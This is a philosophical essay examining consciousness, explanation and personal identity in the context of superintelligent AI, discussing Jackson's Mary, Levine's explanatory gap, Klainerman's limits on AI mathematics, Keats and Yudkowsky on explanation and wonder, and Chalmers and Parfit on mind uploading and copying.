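In "Epiphenomenal Qualia" (1982), the philosopher Frank Jackson argued that physicalism is false. He imagines Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning from black-and-white books and television. She knows every physical fact about colour vision, including what each part of the eye and brain does when someone looks at a ripe tomato. When she leaves the room and sees a tomato for herself, it seems obvious that she learns what it is like to see red. But she already knew all the physical facts, so Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical.

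If the argument works, it also refutes functional accounts, because Jackson counts facts about what brain states do among the facts Mary already knows.

David Lewis gave the best-known physicalist reply, building on an idea of Laurence Nemirow's. He says that Mary gains the ability to recognize red by sight, remember it and imagine it, but no new information. Similarly, a man who has read every book on cycling and then learns to ride gains an ability without discovering a new fact about bicycles.

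Jackson replied that when Mary sees the tomato, she will also realize how little she knew about other people's experiences while she was studying them. This seems to be knowledge about those people, not just an ability Mary has gained.

Jackson later changed his mind and became a physicalist. In 1982 he had held that the feel of an experience has no effect on the physical world. If so, the redness that Mary experiences cannot be what makes her say, "So that's what red looks like." Nor can the feel of Jackson's own experiences have made him write his paper. These consequences are a strong reason to doubt the conclusion of the argument about Mary, though they don't show which step is wrong.

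### The explanatory gap

The American philosopher Joseph Levine drew a more cautious conclusion from the same kind of puzzle in "Materialism and Qualia: The Explanatory Gap" (1983). He compares heat with pain. Heat in a gas is the motion of its molecules, and anyone who understands how the molecules move can see why a hot gas expands and burns the skin. Nothing about heat remains to be explained. If pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres, that would explain why someone with a burnt hand pulls it away and avoids the stove afterwards, but not why the firing feels the way it does, or why it feels like anything at all.

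Levine calls this an explanatory gap. He allows that pain may be nothing more than nerve activity, even if people cannot see why.

Many physicalists accept that people experience this gap but attribute it to how people think about experience. A person can think about pain as a neurologist does, or by recalling or attending to the feeling itself. These two ways of thinking are so different that reasoning cannot lead from one to the other, even if both are about the same event in the brain. David Papineau, a British philosopher, adds that if two things are identical, there is no need to explain why. Once someone learns that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, it makes no sense to ask why they were the same man.

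But the reader stops being puzzled about Twain once she learns the facts, whereas people who know a great deal about nerves are still puzzled about pain. Physicalists have to explain why the puzzlement about pain persists, and they disagree about how. The gap is therefore good evidence that nobody has a satisfying explanation of experience, but much weaker evidence that none exists.

None of these arguments shows that machines lack experience. If no one can work out what an experience is like from a description of functions, no one can rule out experience from such a description either. Rüdiger Safranski's claim that AI has no inner world therefore needs other support.

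### Dreyfus on skill and the body

The Berkeley philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought functional accounts were wrong even about ordinary skills. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he criticized AI researchers who tried to write down human knowledge as facts and rules. He drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people first know the world by acting in it. For example, a carpenter swings her hammer with her attention on the nail, without consulting a description of the hammer.

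Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, later described how people become experts. A learner driver follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. An experienced driver changes gear without thinking, and she may drive worse if she thinks about the rules. Dreyfus also pointed out that someone who follows a rule has to judge when it applies. She could use a second rule to decide, but she would then have to judge when that one applied, so at some point she has to see what the situation calls for without a rule.

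Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his day, which handled everyday situations badly. But today's AI models are neural networks, which learn from examples without anyone writing down the rules. They are closer to his picture of skill than to the programs he attacked, so his argument against rules does not apply to them.

Dreyfus also argued that any set of examples can be extended in countless ways, and he thought that people extend them in the same way because they share bodies and needs. To people, a mug is for drinking from, and its steam matters because it could burn a tongue. This argument might help explain the finding that models make most of their elementary mistakes in visual perception, although the connection is speculative and the models are improving at these questions without having bodies.

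People also show bodily know-how in what they do. An examiner can watch someone change gear or swing a hammer, and an engineer can test whether a robot does it just as well. So Dreyfus gives reasons to doubt that a list of rules could explain human skill, but he does not describe anything that an account of human abilities would have to leave out.

### The Vatican on intelligence and tasks

The Vatican rejects the functional definition of intelligence more directly. Two of its departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence, in January 2025. They observe that AI researchers usually call a system intelligent if it produces the right responses to certain tasks, however it produces them. The departments consider this definition reductive when people apply it to themselves. In the Christian tradition, intelligence belongs to the whole person, who has a body,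 lives among other people and seeks truth for its own sake. It includes the ability to grasp something at once and to reason step by step, as well as moral, aesthetic and religious sensitivity.

According to *Antiqua et Nova*, the functional definition is dangerous because people who accept it may come to value one another for the work they can do. The Vatican holds that each person's dignity does not depend on skills or achievements, because God created humans in his own image. An unconscious person therefore has the same dignity as anyone else. By contrast, Julian Savulescu holds that a rescuer has far less reason to save people who are permanently unconscious.

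Rejecting the definition would not prevent an intelligence explosion, because I. J. Good's argument requires only machines that are better than people at designing machines. Those machines would design their successors whether or not people call that intelligence.

The point about dignity is stronger, because it would still hold if machines could do everything. But it depends on a belief about God that many people do not share. Someone without that belief can agree that a person's worth does not depend on performance, since most parents value a newborn baby regardless of what it can do. That person would need another account of what worth depends on, such as Cora Diamond's view of what people understand a human being to be.

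### Klainerman's list of what the tests miss

Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, makes both the claim about measurement and the claim about explanation. Klainerman, a mathematician who works on the stability of black holes, wrote the essay in October 2026, after OpenAI had released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical papers in one day. He asks what is missed by the tasks that used to count as measures of intelligence, without denying that machines will increasingly outperform people at them.

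He answers that IQ tests do not adequately capture the ability to choose a worthwhile goal, concentrate on it for a long time, and judge when to persist or give up. Above all, he says, when people notice the limits of the framework they are working in, they look for a way out, and may question the problem or invent a concept that nobody had before.

Klainerman also emphasizes the body. Giving a robot cameras and limbs does not give it hunger, pain, fear or desire, and he thinks these shape human thought. He says that the workings of taste, moral sense, faith, empathy, ego and several other attributes "do not appear to be reducible to algorithms and calculations". He also believes that people have free will. He knows that many philosophers and scientists dispute this, but thinks it is hard to deny that people who become aware of an intellectual limitation can take steps to overcome it.

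Klainerman supports the list by observing that ideas can form before they are written down. Albert Einstein told the mathematician Jacques Hadamard that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. Mozart wrote to his father that he had finished composing part of *Idomeneo* but had not yet written it out. Language models learn mostly from finished texts, which leave out the thinking that came before the words. This is a real difference, but it does not show that a machine must think in words, or that it needs to go through Mozart's process to produce something as good. Klainerman also notes that some systems now learn from the results of their own attempts as well as from texts.

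The items on his list support different claims. Choosing goals and leaving a framework are abilities, so in principle somebody could test them. A research institute could give a machine a laboratory for ten years and see whether it found anything worth doing. If IQ tests miss these abilities, it is partly because the tests last only an hour or two. Hunger and pain are experiences rather than abilities, so they belong with the examples of the bat and Mary. Taste belongs partly to each group, because it includes both the ability to predict what people will admire and the experience of enjoying it.

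The argument about free will is weaker, because a machine might also notice a limitation and try to overcome it. Klainerman himself describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI system that repeatedly rewrites its own software and tests whether the changes help. He replies that such systems work within goals and tests that their designers have set. That distinction is fair today, but it is about who sets the goals, and people also have drives they did not choose, such as hunger and curiosity.

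Engineers train an AI model by reducing its score on a *loss function*, a formula for how wrong its answers are. Klainerman also asks what the loss function would be for discovering calculus or quantum mechanics, and how gradual correction could lead from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. This is a good question, but it applies to humans too. Natural selection favoured people who left more surviving children, not people who discovered general relativity, yet it produced Einstein's brain. A process with a narrow goal can evidently create minds that can do far more than the goal required, though this does not show that current training methods will.

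He is more convincing when he says that linking an experience to brain activity does not explain the experience. He compares the mind to software, which needs hardware to run, although a description of the hardware alone does not explain the program's logic. This comparison supports the opposing view as much as his own, because a program's logic is what it does with its inputs, which is what a functional account describes. If minds were related to brains as programs are to chips, a functional account would explain them very well.

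### Whether an AI has invented a concept

Klainerman's most testable claim is that AI's achievements "do not establish" a capacity to invent new concepts and theories. This is more cautious than saying that AI cannot invent them. A good test of the claim is one of the papers that OpenAI released on October 6, which proves the Unique Games Conjecture.

The computer scientist Subhash Khot's conjecture is about a kind of puzzle. In one example, a town is full of clocks, each with a great many hours on its dial, and a pile of notes records how far apart certain pairs of clocks should be. If the conjecture is true, it is extremely hard to find a setting that makes even 1% of the notes true, even when some setting would make 99% of them true. A fast general method for doing so could also be used to quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

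Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. On the night of the release, she texted her husband, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the same university, who reports her messages in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She said that the proof used a completely new and bizarre code with a noise test, that it read like the work of someone on psychedelics, and that much of it was unclear.

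Mathematicians use codes in such proofs to write out a possible solution at great length, so that a few random checks will expose a false one. In a noise test, they check whether the answers stay the same when they change the questions slightly at random. Earlier attempts to prove the conjecture used two established codes, the Long Code and the Hadamard Code, and failed.

Moshkovitz's first remark is weak evidence, because hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs by then. But she then spent weeks studying this one with Khot and other experts, and still thought the innovation was a new code. *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026) includes her summary of her November lecture, in which she calls the code "Hadamard with a noise test". Aaronson says the code has a tree-like structure and the lecture explains how it avoids the limitations of the two older codes.

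The new code is evidence against the idea that AI only recombines existing techniques. An earlier result fitted that idea better. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about distances between points by building a grid in a space of many dimensions and projecting it onto a flat surface. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*, reposted by SoylentNews (2026), describes this as a clever use of existing ideas with no genuinely new techniques. Within five months, an expert was describing an AI's construction as new.

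Klainerman could answer that a construction is not a theory. He contrasts Niels Henrik Abel with Évariste Galois, who both worked on equations of the fifth degree and higher. Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind can solve them. Galois explained why by studying the symmetries of the solutions, and his ideas transformed algebra. So far, the new code looks more like Abel's achievement than Galois's. It solves a problem that Khot had posed, in a framework that people had built, and its nickname includes the name of one of the older codes.

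But it is too early to tell, because mathematicians have had only a few weeks to work with the new code. Galois's main work was not in print until 1846, 14 years after he died. If mathematicians use the code to answer questions that nobody had thought of asking, it will look more like a new concept. Moshkovitz's remark rules out the claim that AI does not invent anything, but leaves open whether it can create a theory like Galois's.

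In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch jokes that AI merely combines known ideas and writes up its proofs badly, whereas most mathematicians have new ideas and write them up well. Very few mathematicians have ever created a theory like Galois's, and very few people are mathematicians. Even if machines never managed it, this would distinguish them only from a few people like Galois. Anyone who based human worth on this ability would also be open to the "god of the gaps" charge.

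### Why a gap in explanation would not show value

Even if Nagel and Levine are right and no functional account will ever explain experience, it would not follow that the unexplained part is valuable. The gap exists for every experience, whether or not anyone values it. A description of nerve cells leaves out the feel of a toothache as much as the sound of Chopin. If being inexplicable made an experience valuable, toothaches would be valuable too. Similarly, Klainerman's list of human attributes that do not seem reducible to calculation includes ego and competitiveness, which many people would be glad to have less of.

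Value may not need a gap either. A physicalist who believes that pain is only brain activity still wants an anaesthetic before an operation. This is consistent, because she wants the pain to stop whatever it consists of. She can also value her daughter's happiness for its own sake. Some philosophers think that only conscious minds have final value. Their view requires such minds to exist, but doesn't require them to be mysterious. Most physicalists who reject Jackson's argument agree that Mary enjoys seeing colours.

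The gap matters more for what people can know about other minds. A superintelligence might have a complete functional account of human beings, and predict everything they said about music, without knowing what it is like for them to hear it. If it then judged that their music was worth little, they could ask what it had left out. But they would have to be equally careful in judging the machine. If its experience were as hard to explain as theirs, they could not tell how much its life was worth by studying its workings or testing it.

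## Mystery: whether a full explanation takes away what it explains

Suppose a superintelligence closed even the explanatory gap that Joseph Levine described. It could then fully explain why a father loves his son, why a change of key makes an audience cry, and why people go quiet under a clear night sky. Many people would feel that they had lost something, and fear that love and music had turned out to be as unreal as the tooth fairy. Whether they would be right depends partly on what they meant by calling love or music a mystery.

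### Ignorance, closure and wonder

People often call something a mystery only because nobody has explained it yet. For more than two thousand years nobody knew where European eels bred, until the Danish biologist Johannes Schmidt traced the smallest larvae to the Sargasso Sea in the early 1920s. Research removes this kind of mystery, and a superintelligence would presumably remove much of it.

A subject can also be mysterious because a certain kind of mind could never understand it. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, Colin McGinn (1989) calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp that property. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron. McGinn thinks humans are in the same position with consciousness, a view philosophers call *mysterianism*. He is sure that some natural property of the brain produces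 consciousness, but he argues that people can't grasp it through introspection, which reveals their experiences but not how these depend on the brain, or by studying the brain, which reveals only more facts about the brain. They can still see that there is something to explain.

McGinn thinks consciousness seems mysterious because of human limitations, not because it is miraculous. Monkeys cannot grasp electrons, but that does not make electrons eerie. A superintelligence might not share human limitations. It could then know exactly how brains produce experience but be unable to explain it to any human.

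Lastly, people use "mystery" for things that fill them with wonder, even if they understand them. An astronomer who can explain Saturn's rings may still gasp when she sees them through a telescope. A complete explanation of love would end people's ignorance about it, provided they could follow the explanation. People have long disputed whether it would also end their wonder.

### The rainbow and the haunted house

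John Keats thought that explanation destroys wonder. In *Lamia*, a poem written in 1819, he complains that all charms vanish at "the mere touch of cold philosophy", by which he means science. He predicts that it will clip an angel's wings, empty the haunted air and the "gnomed mine", and "unweave a rainbow".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, points out in *Explaining vs. Explaining Away* (2008) that the rainbow doesn't belong on this list. Scientists explained away the ghosts and gnomes, but the rainbow is still there after they explained it. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with two beliefs. If he believes he is wearing socks, the full explanation of his belief includes the socks, because light bounced off them into his eyes. If a mirage makes him believe there is a lake in the desert, the full explanation of that belief includes no lake.

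Suppose a family hears what sounds like footsteps in their attic at about eleven every night. A builder finds that the heating goes off at half past ten and the pipes tick against the joists as they cool. The noises and the family's fear were real, but the explanation doesn't involve a ghost.

The explanation of a rainbow is different. Sunlight bends as it enters a raindrop, reflects off the back, and bends again on its way out. Red light comes back most strongly at about 42 degrees to its original path, and violet at about 40. This is why the colours separate and form an arc, and why people see a rainbow only with the sun behind them. Someone who learns this knows more about the rainbow she was looking at. She also gives up the false beliefs that it is a solid object in the sky and that her neighbour a few feet away is seeing light from the same drops.

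Love, like the rainbow, seems to survive being explained. A complete explanation of why a father says he loves his son might include hormones and memories, but it would also include the facts that he drops everything when the boy is ill and is happy when the boy is happy. Those facts are a large part of what it is to love him. An explanation might still remove some beliefs about love. A couple who think fate brought them together would learn that they met because they took the same bus route. Occasionally an explanation might remove the love itself, if a man discovered that he only wanted to be seen with the famous woman he thought he loved.

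Yudkowsky's *Fake Reductionism* suggests why people so often experience explanation as a loss, even if it usually leaves things as they were. People often hear that scientists have explained something without learning the explanation. Yudkowsky guesses that Keats, for example, could not have sketched on paper why a rainbow is an arc. Such a person stops believing in gnomes on someone else's authority and gets nothing interesting in return, only the message that rainbows are now supposed to be dull. The guess may be unfair to Keats, who had trained in medicine, but it is useful to distinguish learning an explanation from hearing that one exists. Most people would receive a superintelligence's theory of love in the second way, as an announcement that the matter was settled.

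Explanation spoils some things, even for people who understand it. A conjuring trick loses much of its charm when someone points out the thread, because the charm was that it seemed impossible. Music doesn't work this way, because the people who know most about harmony aren't the ones who enjoy it least.

### Dawkins's reply and Weber's complaint

The biologist Richard Dawkins took the title of *Unweaving the Rainbow* (1998) from Keats, and uses the book to reply to him. Newton's splitting of sunlight into colours eventually led to spectroscopy, which lets astronomers identify the elements in a star from its light. Dawkins thinks this should have thrilled any Romantic poet.

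Dawkins is right that understanding can add to wonder, but his evidence comes mostly from people who like explanations and have had time to learn them. Someone who preferred to believe in gnomes in the mine has still lost something she enjoyed. Yudkowsky would tell her that scientists took away only a delusion she never had any right to. Even if that is true, she may enjoy her walks past the mine less than she used to.

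The German sociologist Max Weber made a complaint that Dawkins's reply does not answer. In *The Disenchantment of Modern Life*, part of a 1917 lecture, he says that the modern world is *disenchanted*. He means that people now believe that no mysterious forces are at work, that they could find out how things work if they wished, and that they can, in principle, master everything by calculation. He does not mean that each person knows more about the world. A streetcar passenger who isn't a physicist has no idea what makes the car move, while a hunter-gatherer understands his own tools very well. Weber also agrees with Leo Tolstoy that people do not learn from science what to do or how to live.

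A complete explanation of love would still leave people to decide how to act. A father who had read all of it would know why he wanted to sit up with his sick son, but he would still have to choose between doing so and sleeping before his early shift. The explanation also could not give him a reason to stop loving the boy. The ability to calculate what makes someone fall in love is more dangerous than the explanation itself. A company that could work out which words would make a lonely man fall in love could use them to sell him something, which would harm him whether or not he ever read the theory.

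### Evolution and debunking

Any full explanation of love will be partly evolutionary, since parents who loved their children probably raised more of them. Some philosophers argue that explanations of this kind undermine the beliefs they explain. Guy Kahane set out the general form of these *debunking arguments* in a 2011 paper. The premises are that evolution explains why people hold a certain belief, and that evolution is "off track", meaning that it would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified. The argument resembles Yudkowsky's example of the mirage, in which the explanation of why someone sees a lake does not involve a real lake.

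Sharon Street's "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006) contains the best-known version of this argument. Street argues against the view that some things are valuable independently of what anyone feels about them. If that view is true, either human values match the independent facts about value by luck, or people evolved to detect those facts. Street thinks such luck would be astonishing. She also thinks detection is a worse scientific explanation than a simpler one, in which caring for children spread because it kept children alive. She concludes that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things, not that nothing is valuable.

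The evolutionary premise is better supported for parental love than for music. Charles Darwin thought that music began in courtship, while the psychologist Steven Pinker has called it "auditory cheesecake", a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes. A debunker can accept either account, because neither relies on people having detected a beauty that exists apart from them.

The claim that evolution is off track needs more care, because if evolution discredited every belief it had influenced, it would discredit the theory of evolution too. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) quotes Darwin's "horrid doubt" about whether the convictions of a mind descended from lower animals are trustworthy at all. A common answer is that natural selection favours accuracy about some things, such as where a lion is, because ancestors who got them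 wrong left fewer descendants. It is much harder to see how accuracy about an observer-independent beauty would have helped anyone to survive.

The best reply to the debunking argument is that it undermines only attitudes that are supposed to match an independent truth. A father who loves his son isn't claiming that every mind should find the boy more precious than the boy next door, so evolution hasn't misled him about that. Similarly, if beauty depends on human responses, evolution helped shape those responses and didn't lead people away from some other standard. The argument is a bigger problem for G. E. Moore, who thought a world could be beautiful even if nobody could ever see it. He would have to explain how human taste came to match that kind of beauty.

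People who say that love is "really" about spreading genes confuse why the feeling evolved with what the person who feels it wants. Adoptive parents are not making a mistake when they love children who share none of their recent ancestry.

Debunking can still work against particular attitudes. Suppose a man learned that he distrusted foreign accents only because strangers had often been dangerous to his ancestors. He would have a reason to discount his distrust, because it involves a belief about people he meets today, and his ancestors' experience is poor evidence for that belief.

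### Hofstadter and the worth of complexity

Douglas Hofstadter is a harder case, because he had based his sense of human worth on a claim that evidence could overturn. In *Sounds Like Bach*, he wrote that the composing program EMI troubled him because it suggested that the music he loved most might come from mechanisms "thousands if not millions of times simpler" than those behind a human soul. By 2023, language models had made him wonder whether the mind was less complex than he had believed when he wrote his books.

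The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it seems. A simple process can produce something complicated, as natural selection did with the brain. The basic recipe for training a large language model is also fairly simple, but the resulting model contains billions of numbers, and nobody can say what most of them do. Such models may show that something with a mind's abilities is easier to build than Hofstadter thought, but they don't show that minds themselves are simple.

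Complexity is also a poor measure of worth. A country's tax code is far more complicated than a lullaby, but almost everyone would rather keep the lullaby.

If Hofstadter seemed to hear the composer's own longing in EMI's mazurka, the piece did mislead him about that, because no composer had felt longing while writing it. Chopin's own longing can still be part of why Hofstadter hears longing in a Chopin mazurka, so EMI didn't show that Chopin was shallow.

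### Answers that nobody can follow

All of this assumes that people could understand what a superintelligence told them. If they could not, it might leave them with more mysteries than before. In *The bittersweet desire for intelligence* (November 2026), Kim Dae-shik, a professor at the South Korean university KAIST, imagines a machine that discovers mathematics and physics humans could not comprehend even after centuries of research. Kim remarks that nobody needs to explain a vet's prescription to a dog. People might wait outside data centres for answers, as the ancient Greeks waited for the oracle at Delphi, and take a medicine because calculations they could not understand recommended it. Kim thinks that science, which began as an effort to explain mysteries through reason, could end by creating a new god that receives electricity and semiconductors instead of sheep and grain.

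This would partly undo the disenchantment of the world, as Weber defined it. His streetcar passenger could learn how the motor works if he took the trouble, but Kim's patient could not learn why she was taking the medicine, however much she wished to. She might come to plead with the machine as people once pleaded with spirits. This probably would not restore what Keats missed, because few people would look with wonder at a prescription that nobody can understand, even though it is a mystery in McGinn's sense.

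People already rely on some things they cannot fully explain. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors have prescribed for decades although researchers still don't fully understand how it works. Chess players likewise trust computer moves that no grandmaster can make sense of. But in both cases people can check the results without understanding the reasons, since doctors can see that a patient's blood sugar has fallen and players can see that the program wins.

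Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn confuses being unable to produce a true theory with being unable to grasp it intuitively. A physicist might write down a correct theory, derive predictions from it and confirm them, yet never feel that she understood it. Many physicists say something like this about quantum mechanics. If humans couldn't intuitively grasp a superintelligence's physics in the same way, they could still test it and use it to build things. They would be much better off than Kim's dog, which cannot even represent what the prescription says.

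Kim's worry is therefore most serious when people can neither follow the reasons nor check the result. If a machine recommended a constitution because it would keep the peace for three hundred years, nobody could test that claim first. Kim says the bigger change comes when people can no longer judge whether a recommendation makes sense. Advice like this could cause that change even if it were always correct.

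*The Legibility Problem* proposes building some AI systems to explain discoveries instead of making them. This could help a great deal with results that are merely difficult or written in unfamiliar terms. But if McGinn is right about closure, even a perfect teacher would eventually reach something humans could not learn, just as monkeys could not learn about electrons.

In *Catching crumbs from the table*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) describes how scientists might live with this. The story is a journal editorial, published 25 years after a human last submitted original research. Enhanced "metahumans" now make the discoveries, and human scientists interpret them. Some decipher translated papers, others take metahuman devices apart to learn how they work, and a few try to work out from a distance what a giant collider under the Gobi Desert is doing. Critics compare them to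 Native Americans doing research on bronze when European steel was already available. The editorial replies that humans might notice uses that metahumans had overlooked, because metahumans tend to be unaware of human concerns. It also says that the economy is abundant and that humans are in no danger of extinction, which might not be true for real interpreters.

### Visitors who already know everything

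Chris Kempes and David Krakauer are more optimistic about a similar future. In a November 2026 essay in Nautilus, they imagine that aliens land on Earth already knowing everything human scientists hope to discover. People would first have to learn to communicate with the aliens. Learning what they knew might take generations, and people would have to debate what it meant where the aliens' kinds of knowledge did not overlap with ours. Kempes and Krakauer think there might be more interesting work than before. They add that early Western scientists saw themselves as trying to understand the mind of God, and that believing God already had the answers did not discourage them.

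It is less clear that such work would still be discovery. In *Joy in Discovery*, Yudkowsky retells a story about one of the physicists who first realized that stars burn by fusion. When his girlfriend said the stars were beautiful, he replied that he was the only man in the world who knew why they shone. Yudkowsky admires the joy but distrusts tying it to being the only one who knows. He thinks the universe is infinite, in which case somebody somewhere already knows the answer to every question that has one. If prior knowledge spoiled discovery, nobody could ever have discovered anything. He concludes that whatever a person does not understand is still a mystery to her, even if her neighbour understands it.

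The argument shows that a discovery can be worth making even if someone far away made it first. But distant aliens cannot tell anyone the answer, and God did not tell early scientists how the planets moved. A superintelligence would be available to answer at any time. People would be more like someone doing a crossword with the solution printed on the next page. Many people enjoy such crosswords, but they have to choose not to look, which they can do only because nothing important depends on how soon they finish. A doctor with a dying patient could not put off asking for a cure just to enjoy working it out herself.

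Discovery is valuable in several ways, and a superintelligence would affect some more than others. People could still understand things and enjoy working them out, but they would mostly lose the chance to be first and to tell everyone else something new. Yudkowsky accepts that each discovery offers that chance only once in each civilization. As with the climber who found a tent on the summit, this loss would fall mainly on people who had wanted to be first. A woman who studied leukaemia because it killed her brother would presumably be delighted if a machine cured it, even if her twenty years of work then seemed unnecessary.

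Losing the chance to be first could also reduce understanding. Yudkowsky thinks that some understanding comes only from struggling with a problem for months or years, and that people may keep going because they hope to tell the world something new. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years before he announced a proof. Few people would spend that long on a proof that a machine could produce in a minute, and someone who read the machine's proof would not understand the problem as Wiles did.

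## Identity: whether a person survives copying, prediction and radical enhancement

Someone who wanted to understand a machine's proof as well as Wiles understood his own might ask the machine to improve her brain, or to move her mind onto a computer where it could run faster. She would have to ask whether the person who came to understand the proof would still be her. The answer depends on which kind of identity she means.

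### Numerical, practical and species identity

*Numerical identity* means being one and the same individual over time. A woman who changes her name, career and religion is still numerically the same woman, while identical twins are two people however alike they are.

*Practical identity* consists of the commitments, relationships and self-understanding that make someone's life her own. Outside philosophy, people usually use "identity" in a similar sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes as the properties to which a person feels a special attachment. A monk who loses his faith and leaves the monastery may lose much of his practical identity, but he still exists.

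*Species identity* means being human. In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) suggest that a person a thousand times more intelligent than the brightest human ever born would hardly be recognizable as human. She might still remember her childhood, so she could be numerically the same individual but no longer human.

Copying a mind mainly threatens numerical identity, because it is unclear which of the resulting people, if any, is the original. Prediction threatens practical identity if a person seems less the author of choices that a machine can predict. Radical enhancement threatens practical and species identity, and in extreme cases it might end numerical identity too.

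### Moving a mind to a computer

The philosopher David Chalmers discussed copying in a 2010 paper on the intelligence explosion, part of which he later published separately as *Mind Uploading* (2014). *Uploading* is the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer. In destructive uploading, technicians would freeze a brain, slice it, record the neurons and connections in each layer, and load the results into a computer model. In gradual uploading, a tiny robot would attach itself to a neuron, learn to imitate it and replace it, and then robots would do the same with every other neuron. Nondestructive uploading would leave the original brain intact but would need a scanner far finer than any that exists.

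The explanatory gap makes it hard to know whether an upload would be conscious. Chalmers thinks a good enough upload would be conscious but might still be a different person. A dying man would take little comfort in the survival of a twin who matched him molecule for molecule, so preserving a brain's organization doesn't guarantee that the person survives.

Chalmers gives an argument that gradual uploading preserves the person. In his example, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that work exactly as the old tissue did, until no tissue is left after 100 months. Dave seems to survive each operation. Identity is *transitive*, which means that if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. So the silicon Dave at the end is the same person as the original Dave.

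Someone who rejects this conclusion could say that one of the operations kills the patient, but the surgeons could replace only one neuron in each operation. People lose neurons all the time, and if losing one could end a person's existence, any of us might already have ceased to exist without noticing.

Arguments that rely on many small steps can mislead. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to destroy the heap, but eventually there is no heap. Perhaps Dave likewise survives a little less after each operation. Chalmers replies that the matter in everyone's brain gets replaced over the years, so on this view ordinary life might be gradually killing us too. He then imagines the surgeons working faster, over hours, minutes and finally seconds. If Dave survives at every speed, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive having his whole brain replaced at once.

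Nondestructive uploading suggests that an upload is only a copy of the person. Suppose technicians scan Dave's brain without harming him and run the upload on a computer. Call the original BioDave and the upload DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and should keep his house and friends, and that DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave is only a copy while the original brain exists, destroying that brain would hardly turn him into Dave. Destructive uploading would then kill Dave and leave a copy. One reply is that Dave is whichever later being continues him most closely. Whether DigiDave is Dave would then depend on what happened to a different body, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

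Clas Weber argues in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* that a person might survive gradual replacement but not scanning and copying. He says an object lasts partly because its earlier states cause its later ones. A tree can replace its cells over many years and remain the same tree, but replacing every cell at once would produce a new tree. During slow replacement, the old parts of a brain still largely cause what the brain does next. Keith Wiley and Randal Koene object that no speed could mark the line between survival and death. At a thousand neurons a second, for example, the process would take about a thousand days, and the surgeons could always go slightly faster. Weber answers that speed matters only as a sign of how much the old parts still cause. This is a reasonable account of trees, and a boundary can be real without being sharp, but many people find it hard to believe that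 the boundary between survival and death could be blurred.

### One original and two copies

BioDave clearly has a stronger claim than DigiDave to be the original Dave, since he has the original brain. Suppose instead that a scanner destroys a woman's brain and body and makes two equally good copies of her, one in Lisbon and one in Oslo. She can't be identical to both, because they would then be identical to each other, and they are not, since one can catch a cold while the other stays well. Nor can she be just one of them, because nothing favours either. It seems to follow that she is neither, and so appears to have died.

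In *Personal Identity* (1971), the British philosopher Derek Parfit denies that dividing into two people would be as bad as death. He discusses a case in which surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Both resulting people have his character and seem to remember his life. People have survived with half their brains destroyed, so he would presumably survive if only one transplant worked. Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" He compares a man who regards division as death to one who thinks a drug that would double his remaining years would kill him. The only difference is that after the division, the extra years run at the same time.

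Parfit concludes that what matters in survival is mostly *psychological continuity*, the chain of memories, intentions and character traits that links a person to her future, rather than identity. Identity is all or nothing and can hold only between a thing and itself, whereas psychological continuity can link a person to two future people, and most of its links come in degrees.

David Lewis tried to defend the view that identity is what matters in survival. He said that two people had existed all along, sharing one body until the division, much as two bus routes share a road before they separate. Parfit answered that before the division each of them would already be linked, in the way that matters, to the other's future, so even on Lewis's account, what matters is not the same as identity.

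Persons are still real on this view. Parfit compares them to nations. England and the events in its history were real, but nobody need think there is a hidden answer to whether it was the same nation after 1066. Parfit rejects the belief that personal identity involves some further fact, so that whether someone is the same person must always have a yes-or-no answer. Losing this belief need not be distressing. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he wrote that his life had once seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and that the walls disappeared when he changed his view.

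His argument shows that being copied need not be like dying, but copying could still ruin a life. The women in Lisbon and Oslo would both remember marrying the same man and expect to go home to him. Although both would be psychologically continuous with the woman who was copied, they probably couldn't both keep her marriage or her job. So each might lose much of her practical identity, even if she kept everything that matters in survival.

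### Organisms and souls

Animalists reject Parfit's starting point because they think a person is a living organism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* associates a version of this view with the American philosopher Eric Olson. A computer program isn't an organism, so on this view destructive uploading kills the person, however well the program reproduces her memories. The view also implies that moving part of someone's brain into a new body is like transplanting a liver, in that the person stays with the original organism.

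One argument for animalism is that a human animal is sitting in your chair and appears to be thinking, so if you are something other than that animal, there are two thinkers in the chair. *Personal identity* (Schechtman, 2017) describes a reply from some defenders of the psychological view. They say that the animal constitutes the person, roughly as a lump of bronze constitutes a statue, so the two should not be counted as separate thinkers. But even if animalists are right about what a person is, Parfit could be right about what she should care about. Olson, an animalist, allows that the two questions may have different answers.

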